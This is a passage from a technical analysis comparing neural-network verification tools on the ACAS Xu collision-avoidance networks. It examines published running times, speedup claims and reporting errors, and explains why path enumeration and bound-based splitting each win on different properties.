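| 12 | 0.13 | 0.8 | 19,664 |
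| 13 | 38 | 3.9 | over 4,534 |
| 14 | 23 | 13 | over 7,556 |
| 15 | 92 | 9.6 | 342 |

Neurify was faster than ReluVal on every property except property 12, where both took a fraction of a second. The time to check property 1 on all 45 networks fell from four hours to under eight minutes. Property 2 was still the slowest by far, at about eight minutes per network. It accounted for two-thirds of ReluVal's time on the ten original properties and 86% of Neurify's.

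*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* summarises these results as an average speedup of 20 times over ReluVal. It's unclear how this average was calculated. The fifteen ratios have a mean of about 16 and a median of 10, and dividing ReluVal's total time by Neurify's gives 9. Without property 2, the ratio of total times rises to about 22, so the claim is roughly right for the other properties taken together. The claim about Reluplex is even less consistent. The paper gives 5,000 times as both the average and the maximum speedup, but five of the ratios in its table are higher.

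The ReluVal times also match, to the second, those Wang and colleagues had already published. It seems that Neurify's developers didn't rerun ReluVal, in which case differences between the computers may account for some of the speed-up.

The ACAS Xu results also don't show which of the two techniques was responsible. The developers measured their effects separately only on image networks, where adding the sloping lines to ReluVal while keeping its input splitting let it settle 15% more instances on average, and replacing input splitting with neuron splitting added up to 65% more. But those networks have 784 inputs, and input splitting works worst when there are many inputs. With only five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, neuron splitting has much less of an advantage, and the sloping lines may well account for most of the improvement.

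### Did Neurify split neurons on ACAS Xu?

Neurify may not have used neuron splitting on these networks. Bak and colleagues, who ran the program on all 180 instances of properties 1 to 4, describe it as splitting input intervals. They also mention gradient-based refinement, but that fits either kind of splitting, since ReluVal uses gradients to choose which input to split and Neurify uses them to choose which neuron to split.

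The best evidence that Neurify splits neurons is in the supplement to its paper, which reports the depth of the "directed constraint refinement search tree" for 37 ACAS Xu instances. Directed constraint refinement is the paper's term for splitting neurons. Henriksen also describes Neurify as splitting neurons, as do Brix and Noll. All three worked with its code, though they tested it on image networks.

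However, the paper's discussion of ACAS Xu attributes the speed-up to symbolic linear relaxation alone and does not mention refinement. It adds that five inputs are few enough for ReluVal to handle efficiently. Neurify's developers still cut input ranges for some tasks, such as checking how an image classifier responds to changes in brightness. The supplement calls the 37 instances safe, but the paper's main results list 141 safe ACAS Xu instances and 37 unsafe ones.

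Neurify probably split neurons in the developers' own runs, but the published accounts don't settle the question. If it split the input box instead, its ACAS Xu times measure ReluVal's search with better bounds, and the guarantee that it finishes on a rule with no margin would not apply to those runs.

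## Which approach is faster on which property?

Neurify is faster than nnenum on most ACAS Xu instances, but only nnenum solves all 180 instances of properties 1 to 4 within ten minutes each. Bak and colleagues ran both verifiers, along with NNV and Marabou (the successor to Reluplex), on the same laptop in 2020. They published the running time for every instance, and the results are more complicated than the paper's summary suggests.

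### How many instances each verifier solved

The tools ran on the same laptop and with the same ten-minute limit that Bak and colleagues had used while improving nnenum. Here, nnenum ran in its fully optimised form with 12 threads, and Marabou ran with 12 worker processes and the settings its developers suggested. NNV used its exact star-set method.

| Property | nnenum | Neurify | Marabou | NNV |
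|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 45 | 38 | 24 | 0 |
| 3 | 45 | 45 | 32 | 45 |
| 4 | 45 | 45 | 41 | 45 |
| Total | 180 | 173 | 112 | 90 |

Whenever two verifiers both finished an instance, they gave the same verdict.

Marabou was slower than nnenum on every instance it solved and never took less than 12 seconds. It was faster than Neurify only once, on property 2 with N3,2, where it found a violation in 345 seconds and Neurify timed out. NNV was faster than nnenum only on property 3 with N5,7, by 0.2 seconds. On N1,1, the slowest network for that property, NNV took 564 seconds and nnenum took 12.

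nnenum used the free solver GLPK, while some of the other tools used Gurobi, which Bak and colleagues think is probably faster. But they had tuned nnenum on these same 180 instances, which gave it an advantage. They don't report Neurify's settings or thread count. However, its times on properties 5 to 10 are all within a factor of three of those its developers had reported from an eight-core server, so running it on a laptop doesn't seem to have put it at a serious disadvantage.

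### nnenum against Neurify on properties 1 to 4

The next table counts the instances on which each verifier was faster. It also gives each verifier's total time for the 45 networks and its slowest single run, in seconds. Most of the published times are rounded to the nearest second, so tied times may differ slightly and the totals are approximate.

| Property | Neurify faster | nnenum faster | Tied | Neurify total | nnenum total | Neurify slowest | nnenum slowest |
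|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 281 | 4,695 | 47 | 408 |
| 2 | 34 | 11 | 0 | over 4,365 | 422 | over 600 | 125 |
| 3 | 31 | 13 | 1 | 451 | 93 | 151 | 12 |
| 4 | 37 | 5 | 3 | 29 | 62 | 3 | 4 |

Neurify was faster on 147 of the 180 instances and nnenum on 29, but their total times were almost the same. Neurify took at least 85 minutes, counting each of its seven timeouts as ten minutes, and nnenum took about 88. Neurify spent more than 80% of its time on those timeouts, and nnenum spent nearly 90% of its time on property 1.

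On property 1, Neurify was faster than nnenum on every network. The gap was smallest on N4,8, where Neurify took 47 seconds and nnenum 131, and widest on N1,6, where Neurify took 0.2 seconds and nnenum 95. Bak and colleagues point out that the property allows a score of up to 1500, while the score on N1,1, for example, is always below 1. Even a rough bound is therefore enough for a proof.

All seven of Neurify's timeouts are on property 2. On 29 of the 39 unsafe networks, Neurify found a violation within 0.2 seconds, much faster than nnenum. On the other ten, it either took between 3 and 52 seconds or found nothing in ten minutes. nnenum's times on the unsafe networks varied much less, and the longest was 24 seconds.

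The six safe networks, where neither program can stop early, also split both ways:

| Network | Neurify (seconds) | nnenum (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| N1,1 | 0.6 | 10 |
| N1,7 | 6 | 17 |
| N1,8 | 23 | 27 |
| N1,9 | 11 | 29 |
| N3,3 | over 600 | 83 |
| N4,2 | over 600 | 125 |

Neurify was faster on four of the six, the same four that nnenum solved fastest, and timed out on the other two. Its five remaining timeouts were on N1,5, N2,9, N3,2, N3,7 and N5,3, which are all unsafe. nnenum found a violation in one or two seconds on the first four and in 24 seconds on N5,3.

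On property 3, Neurify was faster more often than nnenum, but its largest lead was only about 7 seconds, on N1,2, while nnenum was far faster on three networks. Neurify took 151 seconds against nnenum's 1 on N3,6, 104 against 12 on N1,1, and 97 against 4 on N4,2. These three networks account for 78% of Neurify's total time on the property. On the other 42, Neurify needed about 99 seconds altogether and nnenum about 76.

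On **property 4**, both programs solved every instance within about four seconds, so the choice between them hardly matters. Neurify was faster on 37 networks, usually by a second or less.

### "Faster when analysis takes more than two seconds"

Bak and colleagues report that, for properties 2 to 4, nnenum outperforms Neurify when analysis takes more than about two seconds. This is not a rule about individual instances, so it does not imply that nnenum is the better choice for every nontrivial problem.

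The claim comes from a graph that sorts each program's running times from shortest to longest and shows how many instances it had solved by each point in time. Counting from the published times gives roughly the following, out of 135 instances:

| Time allowed per instance | Solved by nnenum | Solved by Neurify |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 108 | 104 |
| 10 seconds | 126 | 118 |
| 30 seconds | 133 | 123 |
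| 10 minutes | 135 | 128 |

nnenum is ahead from about two seconds onwards, as the paper reports. But because each program's times are sorted separately, the graph doesn't compare the two programs on the same problem. The 120th-fastest run for nnenum and the 120th-fastest for Neurify may be on different networks.

A comparison instance by instance gives a different answer, and it depends on whose running time defines "more than two seconds":

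| Instances of properties 2 to 4 | Number | Neurify faster | nnenum faster | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum took more than two seconds | 27 | 17 | 9 | 1 |
| Neurify took more than two seconds | 31 | 6 | 24 | 1 |

Even with property 1 excluded, Neurify was faster on most of the instances that were slow for nnenum, and nnenum was faster on most of those that were slow for Neurify. Someone who runs either program for two seconds without getting an answer therefore has good reason to try the other.

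The programming language also affects the comparison at the two-second mark. nnenum spends about 0.6 seconds starting Python, and Neurify, written in C++, can verify about 80 of the 135 instances in that time. Of Neurify's 147 wins on properties 1 to 4, 85 are on instances that nnenum solved within about two seconds, where the start-up delay is a large part of nnenum's time. Those wins show that Neurify is the more convenient program for easy problems, but they are weak evidence for comparing the two methods. The delay makes little difference on property 1, where nnenum never took less than ten seconds.

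Leaving out property 1 is more debatable. Bak and colleagues consider the property strange, and they do show the results with it included. But it makes up a quarter of the instances, and Neurify is always faster on those. Requirements with a wide margin may also be common in practice, which would make a program that proves them in seconds valuable.

### Properties 5 to 10

The other six properties each concern one network. Bak and colleagues split property 6 into its two boxes and ran them separately, which makes seven instances. These runs had no ten-minute limit, and some took hours. Times are in seconds, and a dash means the paper gives no time.

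| Property | Network | Result | nnenum | Neurify | ERAN | NNV | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | N1,1 | safe | 13 | 12 | – | 671 | 1,969 |
| 6, first box | N1,1 | safe | 67 | 3 | – | 6,230 | 12,425 |
| 6, second box | N1,1 | safe | 76 | 1 | – | 7,612 | 17,755 |
| 7 | N1,9 | unsafe | 5,948 | 804 | – | – | – |
| 8 | N2,9 | unsafe | 0.7 | 64 | – | – | – |
| 9 | N3,3 | safe | 88 | 393 | 318 | 12,576 | 15,235 |
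| 10 | N4,5 | safe | 12 | 1 | – | 457 | 2,795 |

Neurify was far faster than nnenum on properties 6 and 10 and slightly faster on property 5. nnenum was more than four times as fast as Neurify on property 9.

Neurify was much faster on property 7, taking 13 minutes while nnenum took 99. On property 8, nnenum was much faster, taking 0.7 seconds, nearly all of it Python startup, while Neurify took 64 seconds. Both instances are unsafe, so the time depends on how soon each search reaches a violation. A different search order could change either result greatly, and one instance of each property isn't enough to tell luck from a real advantage.

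Property 9 shows most clearly how much the quality of a program matters. The path enumeration programs NNV and nnenum followed the same number of paths, yet NNV took 12,576 seconds, more than 140 times as long as nnenum. Neurify, which uses overapproximation, was 32 times faster than NNV, but nnenum was 4.5 times faster than Neurify. Bak and colleagues note that without their optimisations, one would conclude that overapproximation is faster.

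The same argument applies to overapproximation. Neurify is only one implementation of bounding and splitting, and a better one might be faster than exact path enumeration on property 9. The authors also accept this, and take their results as a sign that overapproximation methods still had a lot of room for improvement.

ERAN appears only on property 9, the one ACAS Xu property that the version available in 2020 supported. It combines zonotope bounds with mixed-integer linear programming, which searches over the on/off choices of the ReLUs. Its built-in strategy for property 9 starts by splitting the input box into 6,300 regions. ERAN's time of 318 seconds doesn't include the time spent finding that number, but nnenum was still 3.6 times faster.

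### Bounds without any splitting

Neurify's times include both computing bounds and the splitting that makes up for the bounds' errors. NNV's approximate star method shows what bounds can achieve without splitting. Where a ReLU could be on or off, it replaces the two possible pieces of the star set with one larger star set that contains both, so it finishes with a single set however many unstable neurons there are. If that set avoids the unsafe outputs, the instance is safe; otherwise the result is inconclusive.

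In Bak and colleagues' tests, the single-set overapproximation proved only 68 of the 180 instances, all of which exact path enumeration also proved quickly. The largest time saving was on property 3 with N3,3, where the single set took 1.2 seconds and path enumeration took 3.1. The overapproximation failed on most of the instances where it could have saved more time.

Tran and colleagues tested several such methods on properties 3 and 4 in their NNV paper. In the table below, "proved safe" is out of 42 safe networks for each property, and the times are totals for all 45 networks.

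| Method | Property 3: proved safe | Property 3: seconds | Property 4: proved safe | Property 4: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Abstract domain | 19 | 72 | 0 | 7 |
| Approximate star | 29 | 52 | 32 | 19 |
| Exact star | 42 | 1,371 | 42 | 470 |

The "abstract domain" method keeps upper and lower linear bounds on each neuron, much as Neurify does, but without splitting. Zonotopes were the fastest but proved almost nothing. This supports Bak and colleagues' decision not to run the zonotope-based verifiers AI² and DeepZ because their bounds are looser than those of NNV's approximate star sets.

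The published version of this table explains its labels the wrong way round. The paper defines SAT as safe and UNSAT as unsafe, which would make 42 of the 45 networks unsafe on each property. But the text says that approximate star sets proved 29 networks safe on property 3, and the table lists those 29 under UNSAT. An overapproximation also can't establish by itself that a network is unsafe, so the zonotope column can't be a count of unsafe networks. UNSAT here has its usual meaning in logic, that the search for a violation has no solution. With the labels corrected, three networks are unsafe on each property and 42 are safe, which agrees with everyone else's results.

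The abstract-domain row of the summary table also has a misprint. It lists 10 proofs for property 3, but the text and the results for individual networks both give 19. Three of those 19 are odd because they are on N1,1, N1,2 and N1,3, where the approximate star method failed, although the paper describes that method's bounds as the tighter of the two.

Tran and colleagues also report that approximate star sets were eight times faster than ReluVal on property 3, taking 52 seconds to ReluVal's 416. But the approximate star method left 16 of the 45 networks undecided, while ReluVal settled all of them. On the 29 networks that both proved, the star sets took about 28 seconds and ReluVal about 22, so the eightfold advantage comes entirely from the star method stopping without an answer on the difficult networks.

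### Other comparisons of the two approaches

Other papers compare exact methods with ReluVal, Neurify's predecessor, but they are not fully independent. Bak co-wrote the NNV paper, and Tran and Johnson co-wrote the NNV paper, Bak and colleagues' paper, and Yang and colleagues' paper on face lattices. The NNV and face lattice papers also give identical totals for Reluplex and for Marabou's standard mode on properties 3 and 4, so they seem to report the same runs.

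Zago and colleagues, a separate group, claim that their corner-based exact method beats the best published results on ACAS Xu, especially those of other methods that compute output sets. This adds to the evidence that exact methods had room to improve, but the comparison is mainly between exact methods.

In the NNV paper, ReluVal was faster than exact star sets when each had four cores. It took 416 seconds on property 3, compared with 1,371 for star sets, and 27 seconds on property 4, compared with 470. Neurify was also faster than NNV on the laptop, and nnenum was faster than Neurify only in total time on property 3.

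Yang and colleagues ran all 180 instances, with eight processors for each program that could use them and a limit of five hours per instance. The totals are in seconds.

| Property | Face lattices (exact) | ReluVal | NNV (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,312 | 467 | over 711,271 |
| 2 | 255 | 28,019 | 31 timeouts |
| 3 | 511 | 759 | 7,457 |
| 4 | 296 | 56 | 1,157 |

The exact method's published time for property 2, 255 seconds, is far shorter than ReluVal's but leaves out most of the computation. Yang and colleagues note that their method can reuse the output sets from property 1, which has the same input region, and the individual times suggest that it did. Network N1,1 took 82 seconds on property 1 and 0.7 seconds on property 2, with the same number of output sets. Without reuse, property 2 would have taken about 31,567 seconds, slightly longer than ReluVal took. Reuse still saves time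 when checking several properties on the same input region.

ReluVal's total is just as misleading, because 98% of it comes from three networks. ReluVal took between 1.7 and 3.8 hours on each of N3,3, N4,2 and N5,3, while the exact method, starting from scratch, would have needed about half an hour for all three. On the other 42 networks, ReluVal needed about eight minutes in total, and the exact method would have needed more than eight hours. The exact method computes every output set even when the first few already contain a violation, whereas nnenum stops as soon as it finds one.

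Neurify timed out on the same three networks. Three of its other timeouts were on N2,9, N3,2 and N3,7, where ReluVal found a violation in less than a second. ReluVal has a quick mode that looks for counterexamples but may miss them, and a slower, thorough mode. Yang and colleagues ran the quick mode first, as ReluVal's developers recommend. A similar first pass might have prevented some of Neurify's timeouts on the laptop, so its seven timeouts may partly reflect how Bak and colleagues ran it.

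ReluVal's remaining result on this list, for N1,5, is unreliable. The detailed table lists the network as safe, which contradicts every other verifier's result and the paper's own summary. It also lists 387.48 seconds for both N1,5 and N1,8, but the column adds up to the published total only if one of the two took about 41 seconds. This looks like a copying error rather than a wrong answer from ReluVal.

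Property 3 allows the closest check on the laptop results, because every program finished it and no method could reuse earlier work. The table shows the five networks on which Neurify took longest, followed by two on which it did well. Times are in seconds.

| Network | Paths | nnenum | Face lattices | Neurify | ReluVal, 4 cores | ReluVal, 8 processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3,6 | 1,857 | 1 | 4 | 151 | 139 | 223 |
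| N1,1 | 70,631 | 12 | 111 | 104 | 97 | 177 |
| N4,2 | 17,894 | 4 | 29 | 97 | 91 | 174 |
| N2,1 | 16,179 | 4 | 25 | 21 | 18 | 35 |
| N5,1 | 9,461 | 3 | 16 | 21 | 19 | 41 |
| N1,2 | 39,529 | 9 | 66 | 2 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| N3,3 | 7,848 | 3 | 14 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The same networks are hard for the interval methods in all three sets of runs. Of the 45 networks, face lattices beat ReluVal on 13 and nnenum beat Neurify on 13, with 12 networks in both groups. The pattern on the laptop therefore doesn't depend on that machine or on nnenum's tuning.

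The specific times are less dependable. In the two ReluVal columns, the program took nearly twice as long with eight processors as with four of the same model. NNV's exact method took 7,457 seconds in one paper and 1,371 in the other, although the faster run had fewer cores. Versions and settings alone may explain a twofold or even fivefold difference between programs in different papers.

The table also gives some evidence of how Neurify split these problems, which is an open question. On each of the five slow networks, Neurify took between 7% and 14% longer than ReluVal with four cores. Times this close would be unlikely if Neurify split neurons while ReluVal split inputs. ReluVal had also become far faster, taking 416 seconds for all 45 networks, compared with 19,019 seconds for 42 of them in 2018. The simplest explanation is that ReluVal had by then acquired bounds like Neurify's, and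 that both programs were splitting the input box. If so, the laptop comparison is between path enumeration and input splitting with sloping bounds, and none of these results show how neuron splitting would have performed.

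## Why does the winner change from property to property?

Path enumeration is slow when a problem has many paths, while interval-based overapproximation is slow when the network comes close to breaking the rule, because the method's bounds then have to be very tight. The ACAS Xu properties vary in both, so neither approach is fastest on all of them. Properties 1 and 2 are the clearest evidence of this because they differ only in the rule.

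### Same inputs, different rule

Katz and colleagues define properties 1 and 2 over the same input region, so each network has the same paths under both. On the six networks that satisfy both rules, neither verifier can stop early at a violation. These are the times in seconds from Bak and colleagues' laptop runs:

| Network | nnenum, property 1 | nnenum, property 2 | Neurify, property 1 | Neurify, property 2 |
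|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1,1 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| N1,7 | 17 | 17 | 0.1 | 6 |
| N1,8 | 27 | 27 | 0.1 | 23 |
| N1,9 | 29 | 29 | 0.1 | 11 |
| N3,3 | 84 | 83 | 1 | over 600 |
| N4,2 | 124 | 125 | 3 | over 600 |

nnenum's times hardly change. Its single-threaded times also stay within about 8% of each other, with 568 and 597 seconds on N4,2, for example. Neurify took about six times as long for property 2 on N1,1, about 230 times as long on N1,8 and at least 600 times as long on N3,3. ReluVal slowed down in the same way on N3,3 and N4,2 when Yang and colleagues ran it.

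The winner probably changes because the margin differs from property to property. Property 1's limit of 1500 is far above the score on N1,1, which stays below 1. The exact ratio is uncertain because verifiers often rescale a network's scores, and Bak and colleagues don't say whether both numbers are on the same scale. But Neurify's speed suggests that the gap is wide on all six networks. Property 2 requires that clear of conflict not be the highest of the five scores, and its score can be much closer to the highest of the other four.

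The other difference is that property 1 involves only one output, while property 2 compares scores with each other, so errors in the bounds on two outputs can add up. This may account for part of the slowdown, but comparing scores isn't always slow. Neurify settled property 4, which also compares scores, in three seconds or less on every network, although over a much smaller input region.

Property 1's wide margin comes from a limit with little practical meaning. Adding a large enough constant to all five scores would break property 1 without changing any advice or affecting property 2.

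### What determines each method's running time

Each method divides the problem into pieces and analyses them one by one, so its running time is roughly the number of pieces times the time per piece. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) uses the same approximation for verifiers that compute bounds and split the problem.

For nnenum the pieces are paths, and their number predicts its running time quite well:

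| Instance | Paths | nnenum (seconds) | Paths per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 3, N3,3 | 7,848 | 3 | 2,600 |
| Property 3, N4,2 | 17,894 | 4 | 4,500 |
| Property 3, N1,1 | 70,631 | 12 | 5,900 |
| Property 9, N3,3 | 338,600 | 88 | 3,800 |
| Property 2, N4,2 | 484,555 | 125 | 3,900 |

The largest path count is 62 times the smallest, but the speeds differ by little more than a factor of two. Property 7 doesn't fit this pattern, because nnenum followed hundreds of millions of paths in 5,948 seconds, or more than 30,000 per second. Perhaps each path takes less work when it shares most of its splits with others.

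Path counts don't predict Neurify's times well. On property 3, Neurify took 151 seconds on N3,6, which has 1,857 paths, and 2 seconds on N1,2, which has 39,529. A thin margin on N3,6 would explain this, but the published results don't include the margins.

Properties 6 and 9 may show the same effect. nnenum took nearly as long on each of property 6's two boxes as on property 9, so the path counts are probably similar, but Neurify was more than 100 times slower on property 9 than on either box. Property 6 requires "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away, where that advisory probably wins easily. Property 9 requires the network to switch from weak right to strong left, which may well be a closer decision. But the two properties use different networks, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of properties 1 and 2.

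Neurify's running time depends on more than the margin. On property 1, where every network seems to have plenty of margin, its times ranged from 0.1 to 47 seconds, and it was generally slower on the networks that were slow for nnenum. On the 11 networks that nnenum finished in 32 seconds or less, Neurify never took more than a second. On the 12 that took nnenum more than 150 seconds, Neurify took between 3 and 28 seconds. Unstable neurons probably explain the connection, because each one can split nnenum's paths and also loosens Neurify's bounds.

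### The small example again

In the two-neuron example, y = h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Relaxing the property from y ≤ 2.5 to y ≤ 5 reduces the number of boxes for ReluVal, without its monotonicity check, from seven to one, and the number of cases for Neurify from three to one. Path enumeration still follows four paths.

It's also possible to add paths while barely changing the output. Suppose the network has a third neuron, h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5), and the output becomes

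y = h₁ + h₂ + 0.1h₃

The new neuron switches on above the line x₂ = 0.5. This line cuts through three of the four pieces of the square, so there are now seven paths. But h₃ is never larger than 0.5, so it adds at most 0.05 to the output.

For the rule y ≤ 5, ReluVal's first bound rises from 4 to 4.05 and Neurify's from 3 to 3.05, so each still proves the rule in one step. For y ≤ 2.5, Neurify again splits h₁ and then h₂. The largest bound on its three final cases is 2.05, so it doesn't need to split h₃. Path enumeration follows all seven paths under either rule, because a neuron that can switch on or off creates new paths no matter how little it affects the output.

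A network with 300 ReLUs could have many neurons like h₃. A verifier that uses bounds can leave them unsplit when the margin is wide, but it may have to split more of them when the margin is thin, because their small errors add up.

### Finding a violation

Comparing properties 1 and 2 also shows how much an early violation can shorten the search. Property 1 holds on every network, so nnenum has to follow all the paths to verify it. On the 39 networks that violate property 2, nnenum took about 4,404 seconds in total for property 1 and about 131 for property 2, so it found the violations in about 3% of the time a full search would have taken.

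Only N1,3, N1,6 and N5,3 took more than about a tenth of the time of a full search. On N5,3, nnenum with one thread took 141 seconds to find a violation and 143 seconds to follow every path for property 1, so it must have searched nearly every path before finding the violation.

Xu and colleagues' own search moves from one linear piece to its neighbours, and they counted how many pieces it visited before it found a violation. For properties 3 and 4, it found one in the first piece on every unsafe network. This helps explain why nnenum took only 0.8 seconds on each of these six instances, mostly to start Python, and Neurify took 0.1 seconds or less. For property 2, the search could identify most of the unsafe networks after visiting 10,000 pieces, which is about 2% of the 484,555 paths on N4,2, a safe network for the same property.

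Once path enumeration reaches a path that contains a violation, the linear program for that path will find it, even if the violation occupies a tiny part of the path's inputs. Even on N5,3, where violations seem to be rare, nnenum would have followed every path in about half a minute with 12 threads.

ReluVal's midpoint test is more likely to miss a small violation. Suppose the inputs that break a rule form a box one-sixteenth as wide as the whole input region in each of the five dimensions, or about one-millionth of its volume. To be certain of testing a midpoint inside it, ReluVal might have to cut every input range into 16 parts, making 16⁵, or 1,048,576, boxes. It can discard some larger boxes before then, but only where the bounds already prove the rule, and the bounds are likely to be inconclusive close to a violation.

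Neurify found most of the violations of property 2 almost at once, perhaps because it chooses candidates better. Five of the ten unsafe networks on which it was slow or timed out are N1,2 to N1,6. In these networks, the bias towards repeating the previous advisory favours clear of conflict, and violations are probably rarer.

Neurify was faster on property 7 and nnenum was faster on property 8, probably in part because of luck in the search order. The size of the region seems to matter too. Both programs took longer on property 7, which covers the whole input space, than on property 8, whose box has about a thousandth of that volume, as calculated from the ranges that Katz and colleagues give.

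A verifier can also choose more carefully which unsolved case to examine next. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), for example, does this and uses an existing method to choose which ReLU to split.

### Why five inputs keep the path count low

The ACAS Xu path counts are far below the 2³⁰⁰ possible on/off combinations, partly because each network has only five inputs.

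Consider a network with one hidden layer. Each neuron switches on or off along a flat boundary in the input space. With one input, this boundary is a point, and n points cut a line into at most n + 1 pieces. With two inputs, the boundaries are lines in a plane. Each new line cuts in two every piece it passes through, and the number of pieces it passes through is the number of segments into which the earlier lines divide it. The same argument works with more inputs. If R(n, d) is the largest number of pieces that n neurons can make with d inputs, then

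R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1)

The last term counts the pieces of the new boundary, which has one dimension fewer than the input space. Solving this gives

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For 300 neurons, the result depends enormously on the number of inputs:

| Inputs | Most pieces that 300 neurons in one layer can make |
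|---|---|
| 1 | 301 |
| 2 | 45,151 |
| 5 | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 300 or more | 2.0 × 10⁹⁰ |

With five inputs, the limit is about 20 billion. Only with at least 300 inputs can all 2³⁰⁰ combinations occur.

An ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 neurons, so the 20 billion limit doesn't apply directly. The first layer can make at most R(50, 5) = 2,369,936 pieces. Within each piece, the values entering the second layer are still affine functions of the inputs, so the second layer can cut each piece into at most 2,369,936 smaller ones. After six layers, the limit is

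2,369,936⁶ ≈ 1.8 × 10³⁸

This is far below 2³⁰⁰, but still much too large to explain why path enumeration works.

Trained networks come nowhere near such limits. Hanin and Rolnick, in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), bound the average number of pieces in a network with random weights. Their bound for an input cube of volume V is

V(Tn)ᵈ/d!

where n is the number of neurons, d is the number of inputs, and T is a constant that depends on the network's gradients and biases. The number of layers doesn't appear in the formula, although it can affect T. With T = 1 and V = 1, the bound for 300 neurons and five inputs is 300⁵/120, or again about 20 billion. This is only a rough guide, because doubling T would multiply it by 32.

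The bound covers deep networks at the start of training. Hanin and Rolnick also report that the number of pieces typically stays small throughout training, even on tasks where more pieces would help. Their related paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), shows that the average number of pieces along a line through the input space is proportional to the number of neurons times the length of the line. This average does not grow exponentially with depth, although specially chosen weights can make the number of pieces do so.

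The ACAS Xu counts are consistent with this. The input box for properties 1 and 2 fills about one five-thousandth of the input space. If N4,2's 484,555 paths in that box are typical of the rest of the space, the whole space would have about 2.4 billion. This is a rough estimate, because pieces can extend beyond the box and are not spread evenly. The box for property 3 is about 8,000 times smaller than the one for property 1, yet on N1,1 nnenum took 12 seconds for property 3 and 10 for property 1. Presumably more of that network's neurons switch on or off when the intruder is close.

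The small number of inputs also helps explain why the NP-completeness result doesn't rule out fast verification here. Katz and colleagues' proof uses one network input for each true-or-false variable in a 3-SAT formula. Five inputs can represent only five variables, whose 32 combinations are few enough to check by hand. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* proves that, for networks with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, verification time grows polynomially with the number of neurons. The proof uses path enumeration, listing the pieces and solving linear programs on each one. The time can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and the result does not cover ordinary deep networks such as those in ACAS Xu.

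### What happens with hundreds of inputs

An image classifier can have hundreds of inputs or more. A classifier for the standard handwritten-digit images has 784, one per pixel. A typical rule is that the network's answer must not change if each pixel changes by at most a small amount.

The number of paths that enumeration may have to follow can rise sharply with the number of inputs. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, describe finding all the pieces as intractable for most networks, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They also prove that, for almost all choices of weights, a piece has on average at most 2d neighbours, where d is the number of inputs, however wide or deep the network is. This bound is 10 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 1,568 for the 784 inputs of a digit image. The linear programs also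 get larger, since a star set for a digit image starts with 784 variables and 1,568 inequalities, compared with five and ten for ACAS Xu.

Bak and colleagues tried nnenum on image networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs. It worked when the allowed change to the image was small enough, but they report no running times. They conclude that path enumeration is the wrong approach for such networks because the number of paths soon becomes too large.

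Xu and colleagues tested their exact method on a digit classifier with 784 inputs but only 60 ReLUs, a fifth as many as in an ACAS Xu network. They scaled the pixel values to between 0 and 1 and let each change by up to 0.05. For many images, the first piece contained a change that altered the network's answer. For some others, the search visited more than 10,000 pieces before it found one.

A large number of inputs hurts input splitting even more directly. Halving every input range once produces 2⁵ = 32 boxes with five inputs, but 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, with 784. Each cut also tightens the bounds less. If a first-layer neuron depends equally on all the inputs, halving one of five input ranges makes the range of values entering that neuron 10% narrower, while halving one of 784 makes it only 0.06% narrower.

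The experiments in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* support this. ReluVal, which splits inputs, always reached its 20-minute limit on three networks that classify digits once each pixel could change by 5 units or more. One of these networks had only 48 ReLUs, and ReluVal could handle ACAS Xu networks with six times as many, so the number of neurons can't be the main reason it failed.

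Neurify did better on these networks by splitting neurons. The table shows how many instances it failed to settle within an hour:

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Instances | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 178 | 0 |
| Digits, small | 784 | 48 | 500 | 0 |
| Digits, medium | 784 | 100 | 500 | 35 |
| Digits, large | 784 | 1,024 | 500 | 137 |
| Malware, small | 545,334 | 100 | 500 | 21 |
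| Malware, medium | 545,334 | 210 | 500 | 41 |
| Malware, large | 545,334 | 400 | 500 | 176 |

Timeouts became more common as the number of ReLUs increased in both the digit and the malware networks. The malware networks have nearly 700 times as many inputs as the digit networks, yet Neurify settled most of their instances. Having many inputs is therefore less of a problem for neuron splitting, although many of the malware inputs may have stayed fixed because the rules only allow an app to request extra permissions. The medium digit network has only a third as many ReLUs as an ACAS Xu network but still produced timeouts. Its larger number of inputs may not be the only reason, since the rules also differ.

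Neuron splitting works on larger networks only when bounds rule out many cases early. *Learning to Split* (2025) gives a small example in which, once one ReLU is fixed as off, that whole branch needs no further splitting.

Many later verifiers for large networks therefore split neurons. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) calls this the more effective choice for large networks, citing work by Bunel and colleagues. But Bunel and colleagues also introduced a version of input splitting in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), and in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* they describe it as highly effective on small problems with few inputs. They explain that a narrower input box can tighten the bounds in every layer, whereas splitting on a ReLU may leave the bounds in earlier layers unchanged.

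Input splitting also works with smooth activation functions such as tanh and sigmoid. Splitting a neuron with one of these functions leaves two curved pieces, rather than the two linear pieces of a split ReLU. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that splitting neurons can therefore improve the bounds for such networks but cannot make the verifier complete.

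## How far can a verdict of "safe" be trusted?

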